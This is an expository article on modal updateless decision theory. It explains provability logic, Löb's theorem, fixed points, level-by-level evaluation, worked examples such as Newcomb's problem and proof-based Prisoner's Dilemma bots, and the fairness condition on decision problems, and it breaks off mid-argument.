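# When modal updateless decision theory is optimal, and how strong a proof system it needs

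## Background: agents that act on proofs, and the logic of provability

Modal updateless decision theory, or modal UDT, is an idealised agent with a finite list of possible actions and a finite list of possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. It picks an action by checking which statements of the form "if I do this, that outcome follows" have a proof. A small group of researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, developed it in 2014 and 2015. They asked whether an agent that acts only on what it can prove about its own choice does as well as any other agent could in its place.

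The answer is not obvious, because the agent's proofs are partly about the agent itself. Suppose the agent must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so if the agent takes the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. An agent that found a proof of that statement would take the five, which would make the statement true. This circle contains no contradiction, so showing that a given agent never falls into it requires an argument.

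### Two programs with each other's source code

Picture the agent and its universe as two computer programs. The agent takes no input and returns an action. The universe takes no input and returns an outcome, and somewhere in its text it calls the agent: "run the agent; if it returns 1, pay ten dollars, otherwise pay five." The agent's text in turn contains the universe's source code and its own. (A program can build a copy of its own text by a standard trick called quining.)

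The agent has to reason about the universe by looking for proofs, without running it. The universe may run the agent, so if the agent also ran the universe, each would run the other without end.

A search through all possible proofs never stops if there is no proof to find, so early versions of the model gave the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever stops. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) replaced the programs with sentences of arithmetic. "The agent takes action 1" and "the outcome is ten dollars" each become a sentence about the natural numbers that is either true or false.

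An updateless agent uses the probabilities it started with to choose the best rule for turning observations into actions. It follows that rule even after an observation has ruled out some of the possibilities that made the rule a good one. An ordinary decision maker instead revises its probabilities after an observation and picks the best act by the revised ones, which can conflict with its earlier plans. The LessWrong forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives this conflict, called "dynamic inconsistency", as the reason for the theory.

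Modal UDT has no observations and no probabilities. (It can still handle a fully known probability model if each "outcome" stands for an expected value.) It keeps only updateless decision theory's view of what the agent controls. The agent considers what follows from a sentence about its action, including the effects everywhere in the universe that its program, or any provably equivalent program, occurs. The agent therefore doesn't need to be told where in the universe it is.

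### Peano arithmetic, and what it cannot prove about itself

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. A few axioms specify how zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication behave. PA also includes the principle of induction, by which a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, it also holds of the next. For example, PA proves by induction that 0 + x = x for every x. "PA ⊢ φ" means "PA proves φ".

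PA can also express facts about proofs, once formulas have numbers. *Provability Logic* (Church 2022), a set of lecture notes, numbers the symbols and codes a string of them as a product of prime powers: 2 to the power of the first symbol's number, times 3 to the power of the second's, and so on. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so it gets a number too. Because checking a proof is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the formula coded by the second. The notation □φ stands for the sentence "some number codes a PA proof of φ". For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true, and PA proves it, since exhibiting such a number is enough.

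Almost everything later in the subject rests on three properties of the box:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. A system is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and an inconsistent system proves every sentence. The consistency of PA can be written as the arithmetic sentence ¬□⊥, which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. This sentence is true, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if consistent, does not prove it.

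PA cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in PA. A proof of ⊥ would yield a proof of any sentence φ, so PA ⊢ □⊥ → □φ. A PA proof of ¬□φ would therefore give a PA proof of ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of DefectBot, a program that always returns "defect". PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that there is no PA proof of DefectBot cooperating. So when an agent's behaviour depends on a proof search failing, PA cannot prove in advance that the search will fail.

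Löb's theorem concerns sentences for which provability would be enough for truth. If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. The example that prompted it came from Leon Henkin, who asked in 1952 about a sentence B with PA ⊢ B ↔ □B, a sentence that in effect asserts its own provability. By Löb's theorem PA proves B. The proof is short, and both Church and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* give it in nearly the same form:

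1. Suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ. A standard lemma on self-reference supplies a sentence B with PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → φ).
2. Put a box in front of the left-to-right half and distribute it: PA ⊢ □B → (□□B → □φ).
3. PA also proves □B → □□B, so PA ⊢ □B → □φ.
4. The supposition turns this into PA ⊢ □B → φ. But that is what B is equivalent to, so PA ⊢ B.
5. Then PA ⊢ □B by the first property of the box, and with step 4, PA ⊢ φ.

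Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. The sentence ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proved it, Löb's theorem would give PA ⊢ ⊥.

Löb's theorem can both help and hurt agents. It can make two programs cooperate because each searches for a proof that the other will. It also makes the circular reasoning in the five-and-ten problem a real concern. If PA can show that a proof of "the ten pays nothing" would lead the agent to make that statement true, then PA proves the statement.

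### GL, the logic of the box

Reasoning about boxes rarely needs the details of arithmetic. Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL) has only propositional variables, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies, the distribution law □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and Löb's theorem in boxed form, □(□A → A) → □A. Its rules allow inferring B from A and A → B, and □A from a theorem A. The third property of the box, □A → □□A, is derivable.

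A translation of a GL formula φ(p₁,…,pₙ) into arithmetic replaces each variable with a sentence of arithmetic and reads □ as provability in PA. If GL proves φ, then PA proves every translation of φ. This result, soundness, is the easier direction, since the axioms of GL translate into facts about PA already listed. Robert Solovay proved the converse, completeness, in 1976: if PA proves every translation of φ, then GL proves φ. A closed formula has no variables and therefore only one translation, so GL proves it exactly when PA proves that translation.

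This is very useful because no algorithm can decide whether PA proves a given sentence, but one can decide whether GL proves a given formula, using memory polynomial in the formula's length. We can therefore work out on paper what an agent that consults an uncomputable oracle will do, provided that both the agent and its universe can be expressed in GL's language.

GL also lets one replace φ with φ′ anywhere, including inside boxes, if GL ⊢ φ ↔ φ′. The equivalence must be provable, not merely true. For example, ¬□⊥ and ⊤ are both true, but replacing ⊤ with ¬□⊥ in the true sentence □⊤ gives □¬□⊥, which is false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

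### Fixed points

If the outcome depends on the action and the action depends on what is provable about the outcome, the two dependencies form an equation in which the same sentence appears on both sides. Such an equation may have no solution, like p ↔ ¬p, or more than one, like p ↔ p, which every sentence solves. Barasz and colleagues point to earlier work that ran into both problems with strategies that respond directly to each other's output.

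A formula F(p) is modalized in p if every occurrence of p is within the scope of a □. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that every such formula has a fixed point, which is a formula D that doesn't contain p, uses only variables that appear in F, and satisfies GL ⊢ D ↔ F(D). Any two fixed points of F are provably equivalent, and an algorithm computes one from F. For example, the formula ¬□p, which describes a sentence asserting its own unprovability, has the fixed point ¬□⊥. The theorem extends to several equations in several unknowns.

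Barasz and colleagues show that uniqueness also holds for arithmetic. If PA proves that two arithmetic sentences satisfy the same modalized equation, then PA proves that they are equivalent, even if they can't be expressed in GL's language. So an agent's choice depends only on its formula, not on the programming language or how the symbols are numbered.

As an example of a fixed point, consider an agent with a single yes-or-no action A, which acts exactly when PA proves that acting leads to a contradiction: A ↔ □(A → ⊥). Since A → ⊥ is just ¬A, the equation reads A ↔ □¬A. Suppose PA proves this equation for some sentence A.

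- From right to left: □⊥ implies □¬A, because anything follows from a contradiction, and □¬A implies A. So □⊥ → A.
- From left to right: A implies □¬A, hence □□¬A. PA proves □¬A → A, so □□¬A implies □A. Now both □A and □¬A hold, and together they give □⊥. So A → □⊥.

Any solution is therefore equivalent to □⊥. The sentence □⊥ is itself a solution because GL ⊢ □⊥ ↔ □(□⊥ → ⊥). The left-to-right direction is trivial, and the other direction is Löb's axiom with ⊥ for A. PA is consistent, so □⊥ is false and the agent does not act. But PA cannot prove that the agent does not act, because that would prove ¬□⊥.

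cousin_it introduced the idea with four equations, including this one. The general rule there is A ↔ □(A → o), which means that the agent acts if and only if PA proves that acting brings about the outcome o. The outcome may be a fixed sentence or depend on the action.

| Outcome o | Solution for A | Does the outcome hold? |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ (true regardless) | ⊤ | Yes |
| ⊥ (false regardless) | □⊥ | No |
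| A (holds if the agent acts) | ⊤ | Yes |
| ¬A (holds if the agent refrains) | □⊥ | Yes, but PA does not prove it |

The agent gets the outcome in every row where it is possible. In the last row it succeeds by finding no proof and refraining, which looks like luck. An agent with more actions to choose from needs a better rule than "otherwise refrain". Modal UDT is such a rule, under which the agent considers the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the one it is considering.

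Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof, have now verified these results. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi 2026) gives Lean 4 proofs of both incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem, GL's fixed point theorem with uniqueness, and Solovay's theorem. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (Perini Brogi 2021) had already used another proof assistant, HOL Light, to formalise GL's completeness for possible-worlds models, which is one ingredient of Solovay's proof.

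### Adding consistency axioms

An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove facts such as ¬□⊥, and the obvious remedy is to add them as axioms. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent, so PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥. PA+1 proves, for instance, that PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, and that the agent with A ↔ □¬A does not act.

PA+n adds to PA the axioms ¬□⊥, ¬□²⊥, …, ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ is the box repeated n times. For example, PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → ⊥, or equivalently when PA proves □⊥, so the consistency of PA+1 is the sentence ¬□□⊥. The last axiom, ¬□ⁿ⊥, is enough by itself, because PA proves that □ᵏ⊥ implies □ⁿ⊥ whenever k ≤ n, and so ¬□ⁿ⊥ implies all the earlier ones.

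PA+n is therefore PA with one extra axiom. A proof from an extra axiom is as good as a proof, without it, of a conditional that has the axiom as its "if" part: PA+n ⊢ φ exactly when PA ⊢ ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ. PA can verify this fact about proofs as well. Hence the formula

□(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ)

expresses "PA+n proves φ" with no new symbol. For n = 0 it reduces to □φ, as it should, since □⁰⊥ is just ⊥ and its negation is trivially true. Agents of every strength in this series fit into GL, and the fixed point theorem covers them all. How large an n a particular problem calls for is a separate calculation.

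Gödel's theorem applies to each PA+n as well as to PA, so none of these systems can prove its own consistency, and each is strictly weaker than the next.

### What is true and what a system proves

Each closed formula of GL translates into one sentence about the natural numbers, which is either true or false, but PA cannot always prove or refute it. For example, □⊥ is false, but PA does not refute it. The same holds for □□⊥ and every longer string of boxes in front of ⊥. Because these formulas are all false, all the axioms of every PA+n are true.

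Everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, so □φ → φ, which says that φ is true if it is provable, holds for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. The logic S adds □A → A for every A to the theorems of GL, and drops the rule that puts a box in front of theorems. Solovay's second theorem, which Saitou and Noguchi have also mechanised, shows that S proves exactly the formulas that are true under every translation into arithmetic. S has to drop the rule because otherwise □⊥ → ⊥ would yield □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would then yield □⊥, and □⊥ together with □⊥ → ⊥ would give a contradiction.

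An argument that an agent does well typically considers both what the agent's system proves, which determines whether the agent finds a proof, and what is true, which determines what the agent then receives. When reasoning about what is true, the person making the argument may rely on the soundness of PA, even though the agent cannot. cousin_it argues this way about a problem with two yes-or-no choices in which only "yes, no" gives the good outcome. The agent picks a combination that provably gives the good outcome. That combination must be "yes, no", because if the agent picked any other, the provable statement that it gives the good outcome would be false.

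### Where the model came from

The tools came from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Barasz and colleagues, starting at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. An older solution was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects if its opponent's code differs even trivially from its own. The FairBot program of Barasz and colleagues instead cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

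Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written differently. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates" and B the sentence "the second cooperates". PA proves □A → B and □B → A, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and by Löb's theorem it proves A ∧ B. Slepnev had found this result earlier, in an unpublished draft. The 2014 paper generalised it to "modal agents", whose behaviour is described by a formula with all its variables inside boxes, and left open whether any natural notion of optimality applies to them.

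Slepnev then extended the method from games between programs to a single agent facing a universe. The Alignment Forum dates his post to August 2017, but it is older, since Benja Fallenstein already called it recent in the tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic*, which has a comment dated 5 November 2014. The modal version also dropped the "chicken rule", which made agents in the oracle-based versions take any action they could prove they would not take. Abram Demski noted in reply that the rule survives implicitly, because an agent that proves it will not take an action can also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and so has reason to take it.

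Fallenstein's reply to Slepnev's post proposed the definitions used in the later theorems. A decision theory is a list of formulas for the actions, with every variable inside a box, and a decision problem is a list of formulas for the outcomes, without that restriction. This matches the asymmetry between the two programs, since the universe may use the agent's action directly but the agent may use only what is provable. Later posts that link to *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* include the optimality result for modal UDT, from 15 November 2014, and the construction of "evil" problems, which single out a chosen agent for worse treatment, from 10 January 2015.

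## Writing the agent and the problem as formulas, and computing what happens

Fallenstein's definitions make it possible to calculate by hand, for example, what an agent does in Newcomb's problem. The calculation involves listing the actions and outcomes, writing the problem and the agent as formulas, and solving the resulting equations.

### The problem

Actions are numbered from 1 to m and outcomes from 1 to r, with outcome 1 the best. Only the ranking matters, so the agent treats a choice between ten dollars and five the same as a choice between a million and nothing. Equally good outcomes are merged into one, whose formula is the "or" of their formulas.

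The variable aᵢ stands for "the agent takes action i", and a stands for the list a₁, …, aₘ. A *modal decision problem* is a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pᵣ(a), where Pⱼ(a) is the condition under which outcome j occurs. GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas is true.

This last requirement covers every combination of truth values for the variables, including combinations that no agent produces, such as a₁ and a₂ both true. For example, with two actions available, a universe that pays ten dollars for action 1 and five otherwise can be written as P₁(a) = a₁ and P₂(a) = ¬a₁. The more obvious choice of P₂(a) = a₂ fails the requirement, because GL does not prove that exactly one of two arbitrary sentences is true. Fallenstein considered imposing the requirement only for lists a in which exactly one entry is true, but guessed that the change wasn't worth the trouble.

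In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. The agent then takes either the second box (action 1) or both (action 2). Suppose the predictor predicts by running the agent's program. The universe then calls the agent twice, once to fill the second box and once to determine which boxes the agent takes. Both calls return the same action, so the same variable represents both.

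| Outcome | Prediction and action | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $1,001,000 | Predicted one box, took both | a₁ ∧ ¬a₁, which is ⊥ |
| 2: $1,000,000 | Predicted one box, took one | a₁ |
| 3: $1,000 | Predicted both, took both | ¬a₁ |
| 4: nothing | Predicted both, took one | ¬a₁ ∧ a₁, which is ⊥ |

If the predictor searched for a PA proof of one-boxing rather than running the agent, □a₁ would replace a₁ as the formula for the prediction. The definition allows this too, since the variables in a decision problem may appear inside □, outside it, or both.

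### The agent

Let uⱼ stand for "outcome j occurs", and u for the list u₁, …, uᵣ. A *modal decision theory* is a list of formulas T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), where Tᵢ(u) gives the condition under which the agent takes action i. Again, GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas is true. The formulas must also be fully modalized, meaning that every variable is inside a box.

The simplest decision theories don't depend on the problem. For example, if T₁ = ⊤ and every other formula is ⊥, the agent always takes action 1. With two actions, the formulas T₁(u) = □u₁ and T₂(u) = ¬□u₁ describe an agent that takes action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome occurs, and action 2 otherwise.

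The boxes reflect that the agent can't run the universe, and they also guarantee one definite action. Without them, in the problem where P₁(a) = a₁, an agent with T₁(u) = ¬u₁ would give a₁ ↔ ¬a₁, which has no solution. An agent with T₁(u) = u₁ would give a₁ ↔ a₁, which every sentence solves. Boxing the variables on one side is enough. If every uⱼ in T is inside a box, then substituting Pⱼ(a) for uⱼ puts every aᵢ inside a box too, even if it wasn't in one in P.

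### Solving for the action and the outcome

After the substitution there is one equation for each action:

aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P₁(a), …, Pᵣ(a)).

By the fixed point theorem, these equations have a solution in closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ, unique up to provable equivalence. Substituting these formulas into the problem gives the outcomes, where Uⱼ is Pⱼ(A₁, …, Aₘ). Exactly one formula in T is true whatever u is, so exactly one Aᵢ is true, and likewise exactly one Uⱼ. Every modal decision theory therefore takes exactly one action and gets exactly one outcome in every modal decision problem with the same numbers of actions and outcomes.

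"Definite" here concerns truth. PA proves that exactly one of the Aᵢ holds, but it may be unable to prove which.

For the agent with T₁(u) = □u₁, the problem that pays ten dollars for action 1 gives the equation A₁ ↔ □A₁. This makes A₁ Henkin's sentence, which PA proves by Löb's theorem, so the agent takes action 1 and gets the ten dollars. In Newcomb's problem as tabulated above, the best outcome has the formula ⊥, so the equation is A₁ ↔ □⊥. Since □⊥ is false, A₁ is false too. The agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000 because it looks only for a proof of the best outcome, which is impossible here, and never tries for the second-best.

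### Modal UDT

Modal UDT repairs this by working down the list of outcomes. It has two settings, the strength n of its proof system PA+n and a default action. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with outcome 1, the best.
2. Go through the actions in order. For each action i, ask whether PA+n proves "if I take action i, the current outcome occurs". At the first yes, take action i and stop.
3. If every answer was no, move to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
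4. If no outcomes are left, take the default action.

The agent breaks ties between actions that provably lead to the same outcome by choosing the one with the lowest number. Slepnev's original version first collected all the provable implications and then chose the best outcome among them, which gives the same result.

An agent that follows these steps literally needs a halting oracle, because step 3 depends on learning that no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues note that similar agents have computable versions, which search only proofs up to a fixed length. Those versions need careful bounds on proof length, so the theory uses unlimited search.

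To write the steps as a formula, abbreviate "PA+n proves that action i leads to outcome j" as

L(j,i) = □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → (aᵢ → uⱼ)).

The agent tries the pairs in the order (1,1), (1,2), …, (1,m), (2,1), and so on. It takes action i if, for some outcome j, the search for (j,i) succeeds and every earlier search fails:

aᵢ ↔ ⋁ⱼ [ L(j,i) ∧ ⋀ ¬L(j′,i′) ],

where the large ∨ runs over the outcomes j = 1, …, r, and the large ∧ runs over all pairs (j′,i′) that come before (j,i). The default action has one further way to come true, namely that L(j,i) is false for every pair. With two actions, two outcomes and action 1 as the default, the formula for action 2 is

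a₂ ↔ [L(1,2) ∧ ¬L(1,1)] ∨ [L(2,2) ∧ ¬L(1,1) ∧ ¬L(1,2) ∧ ¬L(2,1)].

Exactly one of these formulas is true, and GL can prove this by cases. Either some pair is the first to succeed and the agent takes only that pair's action, or no pair succeeds and the agent takes the default action.

The definition of a decision theory allows only the variables u on the right-hand side, but this agent reasons about its own choice, so aᵢ also appears there, inside L, and is defined partly in terms of itself. Since aᵢ occurs only inside boxes, the fixed point theorem can remove it and leave a formula in u alone. The version of the theorem in Barasz and colleagues adds that any other variable that occurred only inside boxes still does afterwards, so the result is fully modalized and modal UDT qualifies as a modal decision theory. In practice, the removal is unnecessary, because one can substitute P for u and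 solve all the equations together, and by uniqueness the answer is the same.

### Evaluating closed formulas level by level

The equations have closed formulas as their solutions, so what remains is a way to tell whether a closed formula is true. The method assigns each formula a truth value at level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on:

- ⊥ is false at every level.
- "And", "or", "not" and "if" work within each level in the usual way.
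- □φ holds at level k if φ holds at every level lower than k.

No level lies below 0, so at level 0 every formula that begins with a box is true. At level 1, □φ holds if φ holds at level 0. The values of a few formulas show the pattern:

| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | false |
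| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |

In general □ⁱ⊥ holds at exactly the levels below i. The last row is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Three facts make the table useful.

- PA proves a closed formula exactly when the formula holds at every level.
- A closed formula with boxes nested d deep has the same value at every level from d on, and this settled value is its truth value.
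- PA+n proves a closed formula exactly when the formula holds at every level from n up.

The levels are a special case of the possible-worlds models of modal logic. In such a model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it, and GL fits the models where accessibility is transitive and there is no infinite sequence of worlds, each accessible from the one before. The levels form a single chain, in which each level has access to all the lower ones. This chain is enough to test closed formulas, but testing a formula with variables requires branching trees of worlds.

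To prove one direction of the first fact, we check that GL's axioms hold at every level. Only Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, needs an argument. Suppose □(□φ → φ) holds at level k but φ fails at some level below k. Let j be the lowest level where φ fails. Then φ holds at every level below j, so □φ holds at j. Since j is below k, □φ → φ also holds at j. So φ holds at j, which is a contradiction.

The other direction rests on a normal form theorem, which Boolos (2010) places among the oldest results of the subject in *On GL*, a chapter of the textbook *The Logic of Provability*. GL proves that every closed formula is equivalent to a combination of the formulas ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥, … built using only the ordinary connectives. GL also proves that each formula in this sequence implies the next. The only patterns GL allows are therefore those in which the formulas are false up to some point and true from there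 on, and each such pattern occurs at some level. So a combination that is true at every level is true under every pattern GL allows, and it can be proved from these implications by propositional logic.

The second fact follows by induction on the nesting. If φ has settled by level d − 1, then levels 0 to d − 1 cover every value φ takes, so □φ has settled by level d. Its settled value is "true" exactly when φ holds at all levels. By the first fact, this happens exactly when PA proves φ, which is what □φ means. PA+n proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ. Since ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false below level n and true from level n on, PA+n proves φ exactly when φ holds at every level from n up.

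One can think of level k as an imaginary situation in which PA+k is inconsistent but the weaker systems before it are consistent. At level 0, PA itself is inconsistent and proves everything. All these systems are consistent in the natural numbers, so no level describes the natural numbers. But for any one formula, all high enough levels agree with the natural numbers on whether it is true.

### Solving the equations by levels

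The same procedure solves fixed point equations, even without a formula for the solution. If p ↔ F(p) and p occurs in F only inside boxes, then the value of p at each level depends only on its values at lower levels, so we can fill in the table from level 0 upwards. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* does this for Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p. At level 0, □p is true, so p is false. At every higher level, □p is false because p is false at level 0, so p is true. The sentence ¬□⊥ is also false only at level 0, so p is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is the known fixed point.

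One can always read a formula off the table in this way. The formula □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ᵏ⊥ is true only at level k (Arbital mistakenly omits the negation sign), and joining such formulas with "or" gives a formula that is true at exactly the levels in any chosen finite set. If a sentence fails at only finitely many levels, one writes the formula for those levels and negates it.

We don't know the solution in advance, so we can't use the depth of its boxes to decide when to stop. Instead, we record the value of every boxed formula in the equations at each level, including boxes inside other boxes, and stop when none changes from one level to the next. The values at one level determine which boxes become false at the next, so if no box changes between two successive levels, no box ever changes again. A boxed formula that has become false never becomes true again, so the table settles after at most as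 many levels as there are different boxed formulas. Checking only whether the action has stopped changing is not enough, as an example below shows.

Modal UDT's search formula □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ) holds at level k if φ holds at each of the levels n, n + 1, …, k − 1. At levels 0 to n there are no such levels to check, so every search succeeds, and modal UDT takes action 1, the first action it tries. A search can fail only from level n + 1 onward.

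### Three worked problems

Suppose the agent uses plain PA, so n = 0 and L(j,i) holds at level k if aᵢ → uⱼ holds at every level below k. The table below is for the problem that pays ten dollars for action 1 and five otherwise.

| Level | L(1,1): action 1 gives ten | L(1,2): action 2 gives ten | L(2,1): action 1 gives five | L(2,2): action 2 gives five | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
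| 0 | true | true | true | true | 1 | ten |
| 1 | true | true | false | true | 1 | ten |
| 2 | true | true | false | true | 1 | ten |

No box changes between levels 1 and 2, so the table stays the same at all later levels. The agent takes action 1 and gets ten dollars. It takes action 1 at every level, so PA proves that it does. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes action 2, it gets ten dollars", which is true only because the agent doesn't take action 2. Spurious implications like this one cause trouble in the five-and-ten problem, but here it does no harm because the agent already gets the best outcome.

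To test whether the agent succeeded only because the better action comes first, we can swap the payments, so that action 2 gives ten dollars and action 1 gives five. Then P₁(a) = ¬a₁ and P₂(a) = a₁.

| Level | L(1,1): action 1 gives ten | L(1,2): action 2 gives ten | L(2,1): action 1 gives five | L(2,2): action 2 gives five | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | 1 | five |
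| 1 | false | true | true | true | 2 | ten |
| 2 | false | true | true | false | 2 | ten |
| 3 | false | true | true | false | 2 | ten |

The agent again gets ten dollars, but the statement "the agent takes action 2" is now false at level 0. The statement is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so PA+1 can prove it but PA cannot. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+n takes action 1 at levels 0 to n and action 2 at every level above n. It therefore takes the right action for every n, but PA+n cannot prove that it will.

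In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, the agent has eight searches, two for each of the four outcomes. We only need to show which search succeeds first.

| Level | First successful search | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One box gives $1,001,000 | One box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | Both boxes give $1,001,000 | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| 2 | One box gives $1,000,000 | One box | $1,000,000 |
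| 3 | One box gives $1,000,000 | One box | $1,000,000 |

At level 1 the agent takes both boxes. It did not take both at level 0, so "if I take both, I get $1,001,000" is true there simply because its "if" part is false. At level 1 the agent gets only $1,000 from taking both boxes, so by level 2 this implication has failed. The implication from one box to $1,000,000 is true at every level, since the formula for that outcome is a₁ itself. All eight boxed formulas have the same values at level 3 as at level 2, and the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

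The action changes twice before it settles, so stopping at level 1 would give the wrong choice. It changes only because the list includes $1,001,000, an outcome that cannot happen. Without that line, the first search would succeed at every level, and PA would prove that the agent takes one box. With it, that sentence fails at level 1, so neither PA nor PA+1 proves it, but PA+2 does. The agent's final action and payment are the same with or without the line.

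### The Haskell program

Filling in such tables by hand gets tedious as the number of boxes grows, but it is easy to automate. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma, had written a program that works out what two modal agents do against each other. *A primer on provability logic* reports that the program was efficient enough to verify the paper's examples, but leaves open whether its techniques would also work for UDT.

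PrudentBot, from the same paper, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues remark that the second search has to use a stronger system than the first, or PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with itself. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, "PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot" is equivalent to □⊥, which is true at level 0 and false from level 1 on. A search in PA+1 ignores level 0, so when PrudentBot plays itself, the second condition holds at every level. If p is "PrudentBot cooperates with itself", the first condition then gives p ↔ □p, so p holds at every level. A search in PA would include level 0, where "PrudentBot defects against DefectBot" is false. The second condition would then be false from level 1 on, and the two copies would defect.

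In February 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, extended the program with an implementation of modal UDT in the programming language Haskell. Their definition is a few lines long and follows the algorithm closely, with an outer loop over the outcomes, an inner loop over the actions, and a test for provability in PA+n. Users can change the strength n, the universe and the default action to see what the agent does.

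The worst case mentioned in the primer, where deciding provability in GL takes a great deal of computation, concerns formulas with variables. An agent and a problem produce closed formulas, for which the work grows only polynomially with the size of the equations. The number of levels is at most the number of different boxed formulas, and evaluating one level takes a single pass through the equations. Modal UDT with m actions and r outcomes contributes m × r search formulas and the n boxes of its consistency axiom, and the problem contributes any boxes of its own.

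Fallenstein and Soares tried the program on the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. The program computed that modal UDT takes its default action there, which contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard. They rechecked the proof and found a mistake, and the corrected proof agreed with the program. Fallenstein had warned that the code was written quickly and came with no guarantee of correctness, so its output alone would not have settled the matter. Mistakes in reasoning about nested provability operators are easy to make and hard to see, and a second calculation by levels, by hand or by machine, can catch them with little effort.

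## Checking that the problem rewards only the action taken

Some decision problems pay an agent for how it reasons as well as for what it does. In an extreme case from *Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky 2017), an agent that chooses X over Y gets $10 if it chose X because X comes earlier in the alphabet, and nothing if it had another reason, such as wanting the money. Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if the payoffs depend only on the agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. The alphabet problem is unfair, so an agent that misses the $10 has not necessarily chosen badly.

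The guarantee for modal UDT covers only fair problems, and its proof needs a version of fairness that GL can work with.

### The formal condition

Let a = a₁, …, aₘ and b = b₁, …, bₘ be the action variables of two agents that face the same problem P. Write a ↔ b for "a₁ ↔ b₁, and a₂ ↔ b₂, and so on", and read P(a) ↔ P(b) the same way for the outcomes. The problem is *provably extensional* if

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

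In words, GL proves that two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. The proof can't use anything else about the agents, since a and b are just variables. Yudkowsky's definition also mentions policies, but a modal agent makes only one choice. If a universe calls the agent several times with different inputs, each numbered action can stand for a complete set of responses.

If every action variable in P stands outside the boxes, then P is provably extensional. Every boxed formula in P is then closed, so its truth value is the same for every agent. The rest of P consists of "and", "or", "not" and "if", which always give the same result for the same inputs. The extensionality condition is therefore a propositional tautology, and GL proves every tautology. For example, the problem that pays ten dollars for action 1 and five otherwise has P₁(a) = a₁ and P₂(a) = ¬a₁. The condition then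 requires that if a₁ ↔ b₁ and a₂ ↔ b₂, then a₁ ↔ b₁ and ¬a₁ ↔ ¬b₁.

### Why some problems fail

A modal decision problem does not automatically satisfy the extensionality condition. GL lets us replace a formula with an equivalent one inside a box only if GL has proved the equivalence. In the extensionality condition, a ↔ b is only an assumption, and GL does not in general prove that this assumption makes a and b interchangeable inside boxes.

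Fallenstein's counterexample uses the familiar pair of true formulas ⊤ and ¬□⊥. Suppose the best outcome has the formula □a₁. If this problem were provably extensional, GL would prove

(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

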